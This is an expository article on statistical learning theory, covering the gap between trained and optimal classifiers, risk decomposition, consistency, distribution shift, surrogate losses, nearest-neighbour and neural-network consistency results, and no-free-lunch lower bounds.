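# How far a trained classifier can be from the best possible one, with finite data and under distribution shift

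## The trained classifier, the optimal classifier and the gap between them

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input. A spam filter, for example, takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". In supervised learning, a training algorithm receives labelled examples and returns a rule that fits them, which people then apply to new inputs. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how good such a rule can be. It began in Russia in the 1960s and became widely popular in the 1990s, according to von Luxburg and Schölkopf's survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008).

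Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes when the input does not determine the label, and a trained classifier usually makes more. The difference between their error rates is the excess risk, or gap. We can ask whether the gap shrinks to zero as the number of training examples grows, and how large it can be with a finite number. A gap that does no harm on the training population can also become serious when the distribution of inputs changes.

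### Risk and the best possible rule

The theory assumes that the training examples are independent draws from a fixed joint probability distribution P over pairs (X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the label, here 0 or 1. The learner does not know P, and the standard setting places no restriction on its form. Independence is a strong assumption, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf give drug discovery as a case where it fails. Laboratory tests are expensive, so chemists choose by hand which compounds to test, and the compounds with known labels are not a representative sample.

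For an input x, the class probability η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) is the true probability that the label is 1. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because people sometimes make mistakes when labelling data, such as emails, by hand, or because the classes overlap. In the survey's example of overlap, a person 1.70 metres tall is male with probability 0.6, so anyone who guesses sex from that height alone will be wrong at least 40% of the time. Since η(x) covers both cases, the theory does not need to distinguish between them.

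The risk of a classifier f is its error rate on the population, R(f) = P(f(X) ≠ Y). To find the rule with the lowest risk, fix one input x. Predicting 1 there is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting 0 is wrong with probability η(x). R(f) is the average of these conditional errors over all inputs, and the choice at one input does not constrain the choice at any other. Taking the smaller error at every x therefore gives the smallest average. That means predicting 1 when η(x) ≥ 1/2 and 0 otherwise, i.e. predicting the more probable label. (At exactly 1/2 the two predictions are equally good.)

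This rule is the optimal classifier, or Bayes classifier, f\*. Its risk is the Bayes error:

R\* = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))]

The Bayes error depends on both the population and which features are measured. Measuring weight as well as height would change η and probably lower R\*.

The same argument gives the gap of any other classifier. Where f agrees with f\*, it loses nothing. Where it disagrees, it swaps the smaller conditional error for the larger one, and the difference between them is |2η(x) − 1|. Hence

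R(f) − R\* = E[ |2η(X) − 1| · 1{f(X) ≠ f\*(X)} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A wrong choice near η = 1/2 costs almost nothing, and a wrong choice on rare inputs barely registers in the total. The formula also shows how little a classifier needs to know. A plug-in classifier estimates η(x) and then uses the estimate as if it were the true value. If it estimates 0.55 where the truth is 0.95, it still predicts the right label and has no gap at that input, although the estimate would badly mislead anyone who relied on it to judge how safe the prediction was.

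### An example with three regions

Suppose the inputs fall into three regions and η is constant within each.

| Region | Share of inputs | η | Optimal prediction | Contribution to the Bayes error | Added risk if the prediction is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.810 |
| B | 9% | 0.6 | 1 | 0.09 × 0.40 = 0.036 | 0.09 × 0.20 = 0.018 |
| C | 1% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 | 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 |

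The optimal rule predicts 1 in regions A and B and 0 in region C, and its error is 0.045 + 0.036 + 0.001 = 0.082. More training data cannot bring a classifier's error on this population below 8.2%. Region B holds 9% of the inputs but accounts for 44% of the Bayes error, because its labels are nearly evenly split between 0 and 1.

A crude rule is to predict 1 everywhere. Its risk is 0.045 + 0.036 + 0.009 = 0.090, so its gap is 0.008. It mislabels nine out of ten inputs in region C, but this barely raises its overall error rate. The standard error of its error rate measured on 1,000 fresh examples is about 0.009, which is larger than the gap.

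### Where the gap comes from

A training algorithm does not search through all conceivable rules. It searches a family F, such as all linear rules or all neural networks of a certain shape. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, use this to split the excess risk into three parts. Let f_F be the member of the family with the lowest risk on the population, let f_n be the member with the fewest errors on the n training examples, and let g_n be the rule that the algorithm actually returns. Then

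R(g_n) − R\* = [R(f_F) − R\*] + [R(f_n) − R(f_F)] + [R(g_n) − R(f_n)]

The middle terms cancel, so the equation holds without assumptions. Bottou and Bousquet state it as an average over training sets. The first bracket is the approximation error, which is positive when the family is too small to contain a rule as good as f\*. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the best rule on a finite sample may not be the best rule on the population. The third is the optimisation error, which arises when training stops before finding f_n.

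The rule that always predicts 1 can arise in each of these ways. If the family contains only the two constant rules, "always 1" is the best rule in it, and the gap of 0.008 is entirely approximation error. If the family instead allows a separate prediction for each region, it contains f\*, but a sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of including nothing from region C. An algorithm that falls back on the most common label will then predict 1 there, and the gap is estimation error. The algorithm may also have an enormous sample but stop early, after it has fitted the common inputs and before it has fitted the rare ones. The error rate is 9.0% in every case, so the engineer can't tell from it whether to enlarge the family, collect more data or train for longer.

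Estimation error also affects region B, where mistakes are common but small. A sample of 100 contains about nine inputs from B, and a majority vote among nine labels with η = 0.6 is wrong about 27% of the time. A mistake raises the probability of error by 0.2 for each input in B, compared with 0.8 for each input in C.

A model family can have zero approximation error even if it is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the true relation between input and label. The family may get every value of η wrong and still contain a rule that falls on the correct side of 1/2 everywhere. The approximation and estimation terms are never negative, but the optimisation term can be, because f_n is the best rule on the sample and not on the population. An optimiser that stops before reaching f_n may therefore find a rule with lower error on the population.

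Bottou and Bousquet explain that a larger family lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, while more examples lower the estimation error. A looser optimisation tolerance raises the optimisation error but saves computing time, which can be used to process more examples. They call a problem small-scale when the number of examples is the limiting factor, and large-scale when computing time is. In a large-scale problem, a rough fit to all the data can beat a precise fit to part of it. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) still presents the excess risk in these terms.

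Reducing approximation error need not increase estimation error, though the trade-off between them is often treated as a law. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) points out that when an equation adds three terms, one doesn't have to rise because another falls. This matters for very large neural networks. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) observes that some networks in practical use are so large that the classical trade-off would suggest they cannot learn at all. The theory does not prove this, because it only gives upper bounds on the error, and the error can be small even when the bound is too large to be useful.

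### What "consistent" can mean

An estimator is any rule that turns a sample into a result, such as a number or a classifier. Statisticians call some estimators consistent, a term with at least three meanings that matter for the gap.

An estimator is Fisher consistent if it gives the right answer when applied to the whole population instead of a sample. For example, the share of 1s among the labels in region C is Fisher consistent because it is exactly 0.1 on the whole population. Convergence is a different property, since the share plus 1/n still converges to 0.1 as the sample size n grows but is not Fisher consistent.

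For classifiers, Fisher consistency is usually a property of the loss that the algorithm minimises. Finding the rule with the fewest training errors is computationally hard even for linear rules, so most algorithms minimise a surrogate, such as the logistic loss, which is smoother and easier to handle. A surrogate is Fisher consistent if the function that minimises its population average makes the same decisions as the optimal classifier. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) requires this for every distribution and allows the two kinds of mistake to be weighted differently. The guarantee concerns the population minimiser, so it does not cover the error from training on a finite sample. It also assumes that the family of functions available to the algorithm contains that minimiser.

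The other two meanings concern what happens as n grows. A method is consistent with respect to its family if R(f_n) converges to R(f_F), the risk of the best member. It is Bayes-consistent if R(f_n) converges to R\*, the lowest risk of any rule. In both cases, convergence means that for every ε > 0, the probability that the difference exceeds ε goes to zero. Convergence is defined in terms of probability because an unlucky sample with many misleading labels is possible at any n, though it becomes less likely as n grows.

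The three-region example shows the difference between the two properties. On this population 91% of labels are 1, so a method that predicts the sample's most common label for every input will, with enough data, almost surely predict 1 everywhere. This method is consistent with respect to the family of constant rules, but its gap stays at 0.008 however much data is added. If the method instead takes a majority vote within each region, its gap goes to zero. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf remark that authors commonly call both properties simply "consistent", so a reader has to check which classifier a given theorem uses as its reference. The theory has traditionally concentrated on consistency within a family. For the gap to go to zero, the approximation error must vanish as well, typically because the family grows with the sample at a controlled rate.

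### When the population changes

So far, the training examples and later inputs have come from the same distribution. When their distributions differ, the training examples come from the source distribution and the later inputs from the target distribution. Learning is hopeless if there are no limits on how the two can differ. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight. The pictures stay the same, so new unlabelled pictures would not reveal the change. Researchers therefore study restricted kinds of shift, each of which keeps some part of the joint distribution fixed.

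Covariate shift is a change in how often inputs occur while η(x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dark images become more common, but what any particular image shows does not change. In the three-region example, covariate shift changes the shares of 90%, 9% and 1% but not the η values. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists a change in the weights of subpopulations as a separate kind of shift, but the two coincide here because the input alone determines the region. Since f\* depends on x only through η(x), it remains optimal after any covariate shift, provided it was optimal at every input, not just the common ones. *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that a suboptimal classifier has no such guarantee.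 The Bayes error can also change because it is an average over the inputs, so a higher error rate after a shift does not by itself show that the gap has widened.

Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses medical diagnosis as its motivating example. Diseases cause symptoms, so when a disease spreads, more people are ill but each ill person has much the same symptoms as before. Label shift changes η. Suppose that η = 0.2 for certain symptoms, or odds of 1 to 4, and that the odds of the disease among patients rise eightfold in an epidemic. The same symptoms now give odds of 8 to 4, or η of about 0.67, and the optimal prediction changes from healthy to ill.

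Concept shift is a direct change in η(x), meaning that the correct label for the same input changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which change over time, so doctors may diagnose a patient today whom they would not have diagnosed in the past. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, still sorts distribution shift into these same three categories.

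Real cases do not always fit one category. The textbook describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy comparison group. The two groups differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else, so a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly without learning anything about the disease. The textbook calls this extreme covariate shift, which seems too narrow because η changed along with the inputs. Almost every older man in the startup's data was ill, whereas many of the men who would later take the test would be healthy.

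Sometimes the question of whether η changed has no clear answer. If a classifier is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied only to cartoons, no input occurs in both distributions. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in the label given the input is ill-defined under such a mismatch. Saying that η stayed the same is then an assumption about cartoons that we cannot test with the photographs.

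### Declining to answer

A classifier can also reject some inputs, or abstain, meaning that it declines to predict and incurs a stated penalty. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes such a system as a classifier paired with a selection function, which gives the probability of accepting the classifier's prediction at each input. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate on that share. If the optimal classifier in the three-region example abstains throughout region B, its coverage is 91% and its selective risk is 0.046 / 0.91, or about 0.051, compared with an error rate of 0.082 when it always answers. Neither coverage nor selective risk is very informative alone, since a system can often reach a low selective risk by answering almost nothing. When the penalty and η are both known,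 Chow's rule (1970) determines which inputs to reject.

### Which evidence includes the optimum

Nobody can compute R(f) or R\* without knowing P. Theorems avoid this problem because the optimum is part of what they state, and in a simulation the researcher chooses η and can calculate R\* exactly. On some benchmarks, researchers can estimate R\*, for instance from several people's labels for the same input. A reanalysis of a single dataset usually has only one label per input, and records of deployed systems give at best an error rate, which can't be divided into Bayes error and gap. Comparing two classifiers on the same population is more informative than a single figure, because R\* cancels out of the difference between their risks. If one has an error rate two percentage points lower, the other has a gap of at least two points, though the better one's gap remains unknown.

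## What theory proves about unlimited data

A training method is universally Bayes-consistent if its gap goes to zero as the training data grows, for every distribution P. Its users can therefore rely on approaching the optimal classifier without knowing anything about P. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf recount that nobody knew whether such a method existed until 1977, when Charles Stone proved that one of the simplest classifiers in use has this property.

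### Voting among nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training examples whose inputs are closest to a new input x and predicts the label that most of them have. For inputs that are vectors with a fixed number of coordinates, Stone's theorem guarantees that R(f_n) converges to R\* for every P if k grows without limit as n does while k/n goes to zero. Setting k to roughly log n meets both conditions.

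The growth of k removes the noise in the labels. Suppose instead that k stays at 1. With enough data, the nearest neighbour of x is so close that its label is 1 with probability of about η(x), independently of the label at x itself. Two independent draws of this kind disagree with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)), so this is the classifier's error at x however large the sample becomes. Writing r(x) for the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), so that R\* = E[r(X)], the limiting error is

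E[2r(X)(1 − r(X))] = 2R\* − 2E[r(X)²] ≤ 2R\*(1 − R\*)

because the mean of a square is at least the square of the mean. This is the bound of Cover and Hart (1967). It guarantees that one nearest neighbour makes at most twice as many errors as the optimal classifier, and none in the limit if R\* is zero. The bound is exact when r is the same everywhere. If η = 0.1 at every input, the optimal error is 0.10 and the error of one nearest neighbour stays at 0.18.

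In the three-region example, the error of one nearest neighbour approaches about 0.131 as the sample grows, compared with 0.082 for the optimal classifier. Always predicting 1 gives an error of 0.090, so on that population a rule that ignores the input has a lower error than one nearest neighbour with unlimited data.

A larger fixed k reduces the error, but no fixed k is large enough for every distribution. With η = 0.1 everywhere, three neighbours reduce the error from 0.18 to about 0.122, and a hundred bring it very close to the optimal 0.10. But where η = 0.51, a vote among 101 labels picks the less likely label about 42% of the time.

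The condition that k/n goes to zero keeps the votes local. If k = n, every example votes on every input, and the classifier can only predict the most common label. The classifier can also fail when k is a smaller fixed fraction of n. Suppose k is always a tenth of n in the three-region example. Region C holds 1% of the inputs, so a vote there includes at least nine examples from other regions for each one from C. The share of 1s in the vote is then at least (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.6)/0.10 = 0.55, so the classifier keeps predicting 1 in region C as n grows, and the gap stays at 0.008.

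### From estimates of η to classifiers

The share of 1s among the k nearest neighbours is an estimate of η(x), so Stone's classifier is a plug-in classifier. A general inequality bounds the gap of any plug-in classifier by the error of its estimate η̂.

The gap is the average of |2η(x) − 1| over the inputs where the classifier f disagrees with f\*. At such an input, η̂(x) and η(x) lie on opposite sides of 1/2 (or one of them lies exactly on it). The distance between them is therefore at least the distance from η(x) to 1/2, which gives |2η(x) − 1| ≤ 2|η̂(x) − η(x)|. Averaging over the inputs gives

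R(f) − R\* ≤ 2E|η̂(X) − η(X)|

So any method whose estimate of η converges on average is Bayes-consistent. The nearest-neighbour estimate converges under Stone's conditions, because the neighbours get closer to x while their number grows.

The converse is false, because an estimate can be very poor and still fall on the correct side of 1/2. In the three-region example, an estimator that shrinks every probability nine-tenths of the way towards 1/2 returns 0.545, 0.51 and 0.46 where the true values are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1. The inequality then allows a gap of up to 0.75, but the actual gap is zero. An estimate that is much more accurate on average can still produce a positive gap where η is near 1/2. If it is exact in regions A and C but gives 0.49 in region B, where η = 0.6, it reverses the prediction throughout region B. The inequality then allows a gap of up to 0.0198, and the actual gap is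 0.018.

### Minimising error over a family

Other methods search a family F for the rule f_n with the fewest training errors. The law of large numbers guarantees that the training error of a rule chosen before seeing the data converges to its risk. But f_n depends on the data, so the gap between its training error and its risk may not shrink to zero.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example in which the inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the label is 1 exactly when x ≥ 0.5. A rule that returns the stored label for any input in the training set and predicts 1 for everything else makes no training errors, so it minimises training error over the family of all rules. But a new input almost never matches one in the training set, so the rule is wrong on the half of the inputs below 0.5. Its risk is 1/2 at every sample size, while the Bayes error is zero.

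To rule this out, the training error must be close to the risk for all rules in F at once. Let D be the largest difference between the two over F. The training error of f_n is no higher than that of f_F, the best member of the family, so

R(f_n) ≤ (training error of f_n) + D ≤ (training error of f_F) + D ≤ R(f_F) + 2D

If D goes to zero as n grows, which is called uniform convergence, the method is consistent with respect to F. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that uniform convergence is necessary as well as sufficient for this consistency.

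Whether D goes to zero for every distribution depends on how many labellings the family can produce. A family shatters a set of inputs if it contains a rule for every way of labelling them. The family's VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, since they can separate three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot do this for any four points. A family's VC dimension can differ from its number of parameters. For example, the rules that predict 1 when sin(ωx) is positive have one parameter, ω, but infinite VC dimension.

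A family with finite VC dimension d can produce at most (en/d)^d of the 2^n labellings of n inputs, once n is at least d. For lines in the plane and 100 inputs, this is at most about 744,000 labellings out of more than 10^30. For any one rule, the probability of a misleading training error falls exponentially with n, while the number of labellings grows only polynomially, so the probability that *any* rule in the family has a misleading training error goes to zero. The full proof compares the sample with an imaginary second sample, so that only finitely many labellings matter. Minimising training error is consistent with respect to F for every distribution if and only if F has finite VC dimension.

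But training with a fixed family of finite VC dimension only approaches the best classifier in that family. To approach the optimal classifier whatever P is, the family must grow with the sample. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give two sufficient conditions on the family F_n used with n examples: its VC dimension times (log n)/n goes to zero, and the risk of its best member goes to R\*. A VC dimension that grows like the square root of n meets the first condition. Growth in proportion to n is too fast to meet it, though the theorem doesn't prove that every method with such growth fails.

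A simple example is the class of classifiers that divide the interval from 0 to 1 into m equal cells and can assign any label to each. Its VC dimension is m, and minimising training error means giving each cell the majority label of its training examples. If m grows like the square root of n, the cells become arbitrarily narrow while the average number of examples per cell still grows. These are nearly Stone's two conditions, with the examples in a cell in place of the k neighbours.

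Regularisation achieves a similar effect by adding a complexity penalty to the training error and reducing the penalty's weight as n grows. The weight must fall slowly enough to prevent overfitting but fast enough that the classifier doesn't stay too simple. None of these schedules guarantees a rate of convergence that holds for every distribution, so getting close to the lowest possible error can take any number of examples, depending on the distribution.

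### Replacing the error rate with a surrogate

These results concern the rule with the fewest training errors, but most algorithms minimise a surrogate loss. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) worked out which surrogate losses lead to the optimal classifier.

The notation is simpler with labels −1 and 1 in place of 0 and 1. The algorithm learns a score for each input and predicts the sign of the score. The loss on an example is φ(α), where α is the label times the score, so α is negative when the prediction is wrong. At an input with class probability η, a score s has the average loss

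C_η(s) = ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s)

Bartlett and colleagues call φ classification-calibrated if, whenever η differs from 1/2, a score of zero or of the wrong sign leaves the average loss strictly above its lowest possible value. A convex φ is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at 0 with a negative slope there. The slope of C_η at s = 0 is then (2η − 1)φ′(0), so a small step from zero towards the more probable label lowers the average loss. Because C_η is convex, it cannot fall below C_η(0) on the other side of zero.

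| Loss | φ(α) | Slope at 0 | Best score | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−α)) | −1/2 | log(η/(1 − η)) | Yes |
| Exponential | e^(−α) | −1 | half of log(η/(1 − η)) | Yes |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | −1 | 1 if η > 1/2, −1 if η < 1/2 | Yes |
| Perceptron | max(0, −α) | −1 on the left, 0 on the right | 0 for every η between 0 and 1 | No |
| Exponential with a kink | e^(−2α) if α ≤ 0, e^(−α) otherwise | −2 on the left, −1 on the right | 0 for η from 1/3 to 2/3 | No |

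The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, passes the test even though the score that minimizes it indicates only which label is more probable. The perceptron loss fails. It is zero for correct predictions and proportional to the size of the score for wrong ones, so a score of 0 at every input achieves the lowest possible loss without choosing any label. A classifier can also come close to the lowest loss while predicting the less probable label at every input. If η = 0.9 everywhere and every score is −0.001, the average loss is only 0.0009.

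Bartlett and colleagues devised the kinked exponential to show that minimising a strictly convex, decreasing loss can fail to produce the best classifier. In region B of the earlier example, where η = 0.6, the score that minimises the expected loss is exactly 0, so even perfect minimisation gives no reason to predict 1 there.

For a calibrated loss, driving the average surrogate loss to its lowest possible value also drives the gap to zero, whatever the distribution. Bartlett and colleagues also bound the gap in terms of the excess surrogate loss, the amount by which the average exceeds that value. With the hinge loss, the gap is at most the excess. With the exponential loss, the excess is at least 1 − √(1 − gap²), so an excess of 0.01 guarantees only that the gap is below about 0.14.

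The guarantee assumes that the algorithm can choose any measurable function (essentially any function). In a restricted family, the lowest surrogate loss may be far above the unrestricted minimum, and the function that attains it may not have the lowest error rate in the family. For example, suppose that a measurement x is 1 for 90% of inputs, always with label 1, and 100 for the other 10%, always with label −1. If the family consists of scores θx with a single parameter θ, any positive θ gives an error rate of 10% and any negative θ gives 90%.

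For any convex calibrated loss, the slope of the average loss at θ = 0 is φ′(0) × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100) = −9.1 φ′(0). Since φ′(0) is negative, this slope is positive, so the loss is lower for slightly negative values of θ than for any positive value. With unlimited data, the algorithm therefore chooses a rule that is wrong 90% of the time, although the family contains one that is wrong 10% of the time. This happens because the distant inputs, though rare, have scores that change a hundred times as fast with θ. Richer families can avoid this problem. Bartlett and colleagues cite proofs that several surrogate methods, including the support vector machine, are Bayes-consistent with appropriate regularisation.

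### The best-fit parameter of a misspecified model

The logistic loss is also the negative log-likelihood of logistic regression. In the one-parameter family above, this model gives label 1 the probability p_θ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). Maximum likelihood selects the θ that makes the observed labels most probable, which is the θ with the lowest average logistic loss on the sample.

If the model is misspecified, maximum likelihood still converges, under regularity conditions that include a unique minimum, but its limit is only the best-fit parameter θ\*, which minimises the average loss on the population. Statisticians also call θ\* the pseudo-true parameter. Up to a constant that does not depend on θ, the population loss equals

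E[ η(X) log(η(X)/p_θ(X)) + (1 − η(X)) log((1 − η(X))/(1 − p_θ(X))) ]

The expression inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the modelled probability is from the true one and is zero only when they are equal. If the model is correctly specified, θ\* therefore recovers η and the plug-in classifier is optimal. Otherwise, θ\* is a compromise between errors at different inputs, weighted by how often those inputs occur, so it can change with the input distribution even when η doesn't.

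The compromise may add few classification errors or many. In the three-region example, if a model assigns the same probability to every input, its best fit is 0.91, the overall share of 1s. It then predicts 1 everywhere, with a gap of 0.008. In the example with x = 1 and x = 100, θ\* is about −0.030. The fitted probability of label 1 is then 0.49 at x = 1, where the true value is 1, and 0.05 at x = 100, where the true value is 0. The estimate at x = 1 is just below 1/2, but this is enough to mislabel 90% of the inputs. More data would not remove the error, but adding a constant term to the score would, since the score could then be positive at 1 and negative at 100.

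### Spaces and losses for which no method works

Stone's theorem covers vectors of fixed length. Other inputs, such as curves or strings, may come with only a distance between them, which makes the set of possible inputs a metric space. *Universal Bayes Consistency in Metric Spaces* (Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2019) determines in which of these spaces a universally Bayes-consistent method exists.

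The ordinary nearest-neighbour vote fails in some of these spaces. It works only if, at almost every x, the average of η over a ball around x approaches η(x) as the ball shrinks. This condition holds for every distribution in finite-dimensional vector spaces, but it can fail in infinite-dimensional ones, even under the Gaussian distributions that statisticians commonly use there.

Hanneke and colleagues therefore analyse a different algorithm, OptiNet. For each of a range of distances γ, it selects a maximal set of training inputs that are at least γ apart, assigns every training example to the nearest selected input, and gives each selected input the most common label in its group. It then chooses the γ with the lowest error bound, which depends on the training errors and the number of selected inputs. A new input receives the label of the nearest selected input, as in one nearest neighbour,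 except that this label comes from a vote rather than a single example.

OptiNet is universally Bayes-consistent in every "essentially separable" metric space. A space is separable if some countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to every point, as the rational numbers do on the real line. It is essentially separable if every probability distribution on it puts all its mass on a separable part. Hanneke and colleagues prove that no method is universally Bayes-consistent in any other metric space.

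The condition is not much of an obstacle in practice, because familiar spaces such as finite-dimensional vectors all satisfy it. Mathematicians widely believe that the standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether any space fails it. In the simplest space that would fail, any two distinct points are at distance 1 and no single point has positive probability, so a finite sample would almost never contain anything close to a new input.

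Impossibility results are easier to obtain when the loss from a mistake has no upper limit. *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses* (Tsir Cohen, Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2026) studies problems in which the loss is the distance between the prediction and the true label. In its example, inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the interval is split into consecutive pieces of length 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so piece k has probability 2^(−k). A separate coin toss for each piece sets all its labels to either 0 or 2^(2k+1).

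Any finite sample misses infinitely many pieces, and on those the learner can only guess. Whatever it predicts on such a piece, at least one of the two possible labels adds 2^k or more to the average loss. The learner incurs infinitely many of these losses, so its risk is infinite at every sample size, although a perfect rule exists. The labels are never noisy, so the infinite risk comes entirely from rare inputs with enormous losses.

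Tsir Cohen and colleagues also characterise when this happens, under a mild technical condition on the family of possible true functions. Consistent learning is possible exactly when the family contains no infinite tree of a particular kind. In such a tree of inputs, each step offers two possible labels, the distance between the labels grows without limit, and for every finite path the family contains a function that matches it. They prove the result only for the "realizable" case, where some function in the family has zero risk, and leave the case of noisy labels open. Ordinary classification avoids the obstacle because the loss from a mistake never exceeds 1.

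All of these guarantees also assume independent examples from a fixed distribution. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) considers labels without noise, drops this assumption, and asks whether one method can succeed on every sequence of inputs where some method does. A method can if it keeps adjusting to new inputs, even without seeing their labels, but not if it stops changing its classifier after n examples. Hanneke also argues that no test on the data can reliably establish, even in the limit, whether a sequence permits learning, so people have to assume that it does.

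### Very wide networks that fit their training data exactly

Modern neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples and can reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones, so the theorem on slowly growing families doesn't apply to them. Classical approximation results guarantee that a wide enough network can come close to the optimal classifier, but not that training will find such a network.

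Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2023), in *Wide and deep neural networks achieve consistency for classification*, construct networks that gradient descent does train to optimality. Their proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs. In a suitable infinite-width limit, each parameter moves so little during training that the network behaves like a linear function of its parameters. The kernel then stays fixed, and the network's predictions depend on the training labels through it.

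As the depth also goes to infinity, the limiting classifier depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The preprint *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (2022) identifies three possible limits. Some networks become a majority vote over all the training data, which is the nearest-neighbour vote with k = n. Others become the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, whose limiting error Cover and Hart bounded. The rest become singular kernel classifiers, and only this group contains optimal ones.

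A singular kernel classifier takes a weighted vote of the training examples, in which an example's weight grows without limit as the new input approaches it, for instance as one over a power of the distance. At a training input, the stored label outweighs all the others, so the classifier fits the data exactly. A short distance away, many other examples also affect the vote. Each mislabelled example spoils the predictions in a small neighbourhood around it, but with a suitable power the total probability of these neighbourhoods goes to zero as the training set grows. The classifier can therefore fit noisy labels perfectly while its error approaches the Bayes error.

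The proof applies to infinitely wide and deep networks with activation functions chosen to make the result hold. Engineers use finite networks, whose parameters can move far from their starting values and whose internal representation of the input changes during training. In classification, the kernel description does not always hold even for very wide networks. Once a network separates the training labels perfectly, the logistic loss can always be lowered further by making the scores larger, which moves the parameters away from their starting values. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) identifies conditions under which the kernel still describes wide networks trained for classification.

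Ko and Huo (2024), in *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, prove universal consistency for networks of finite size with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. The published abstract describes networks that minimise the training error itself, while the preprint describes training on the logistic loss. In both versions, the networks are wide enough to fit any set of labels. Some networks of this kind fit the training data perfectly but behave almost exactly like the memorising rule with risk 1/2, so consistency must depend on which perfectly fitting network the method selects.

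*How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) examines this choice for linear classifiers on two kinds of simulated population, one with two Gaussian clusters and one that follows a logistic model. With high probability, all but an exponentially small fraction of the classifiers that fit the data exactly perform almost equally well. Over a wide range of settings, though, their performance differs from that of the classifiers that linear programming or gradient descent finds. An average over all perfect fits therefore does not describe what a particular algorithm returns. (The "Bayes optimal" performance in this work is that of a parameter drawn from its posterior distribution given the sample. The optimal classifier f\* is a stricter standard, since it requires knowledge of P.)

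*On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate* (Drews and Kohler, 2024) proves that gradient descent does select a good network in one setting. The paper treats regression, which means estimating the average of Y given X. With labels 0 and 1, that average is η(x), so the plug-in inequality turns the estimate into a Bayes-consistent classifier. The estimator consists of many separate networks computed in parallel, which gradient descent fits to the data together. This is much closer to a practical algorithm than an infinite network, but its architecture is still designed to make the proof work. The theorem also describes a sequence of estimators that changes as n grows, not a single network trained on one dataset.

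## What theory proves about finite data

Consistency is a property of the limit, so it gives no information about any particular sample size. For example, a method that always predicts 0 until it has 10^30 examples, and then takes a vote among the k nearest neighbours, is universally Bayes-consistent, but nobody will ever collect enough data for it to become useful. The sample size needed to bring the gap below a given level depends on P, which the learner doesn't know. With some methods, the average gap even widens for a while as the sample grows.

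A more useful guarantee would give one sample size that is large enough for every distribution, but no method can have such a guarantee.

### A hard problem for every method

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to K, all equally likely, and someone tosses a fair coin once for each number to fix its label. After that the labels never vary, so η is 0 or 1 everywhere and the Bayes error is zero. The learner sees n examples and then has to label a new input. If the new input is in the sample, the learner can copy its label. If not, the sample carries no information about the label, and any method is wrong with probability 1/2. The new input is missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/K)^n, so the error, averaged over the coin tosses, is at least

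½(1 − 1/K)^n

An average can't exceed its largest term, so at least one set of labels gives an error this high. K can be as large as we like. The error is at least 0.495 with n = 100 and K = 10,000, and also with n = 100 million and K = 10 billion. So for any method and any n, some noiseless problem leaves the expected error as close to 1/2 as we like. Theorems of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems.

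However, the hard problem changes with n. If K stays at 10,000 while n grows to 100,000, memorising the labels reduces the error to about 0.00002. The theorem therefore does not rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a gap below c/n where the constant c may depend on the distribution.

A second theorem rules this out. For any sequence a_n that decreases to zero, starting no higher than 1/16, and any method, there is a single noiseless distribution on which the expected error is at least a_n at every n. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) cites Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), the standard reference, for such slow rates. The proof again uses coin-toss labels, but with infinitely many inputs of unequal probability, so that the total probability of the inputs missing from the sample falls as slowly as required. If the error falls like 1/log n, for example,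 halving it requires squaring the sample size, from a thousand examples to a million, and halving it again requires a trillion.

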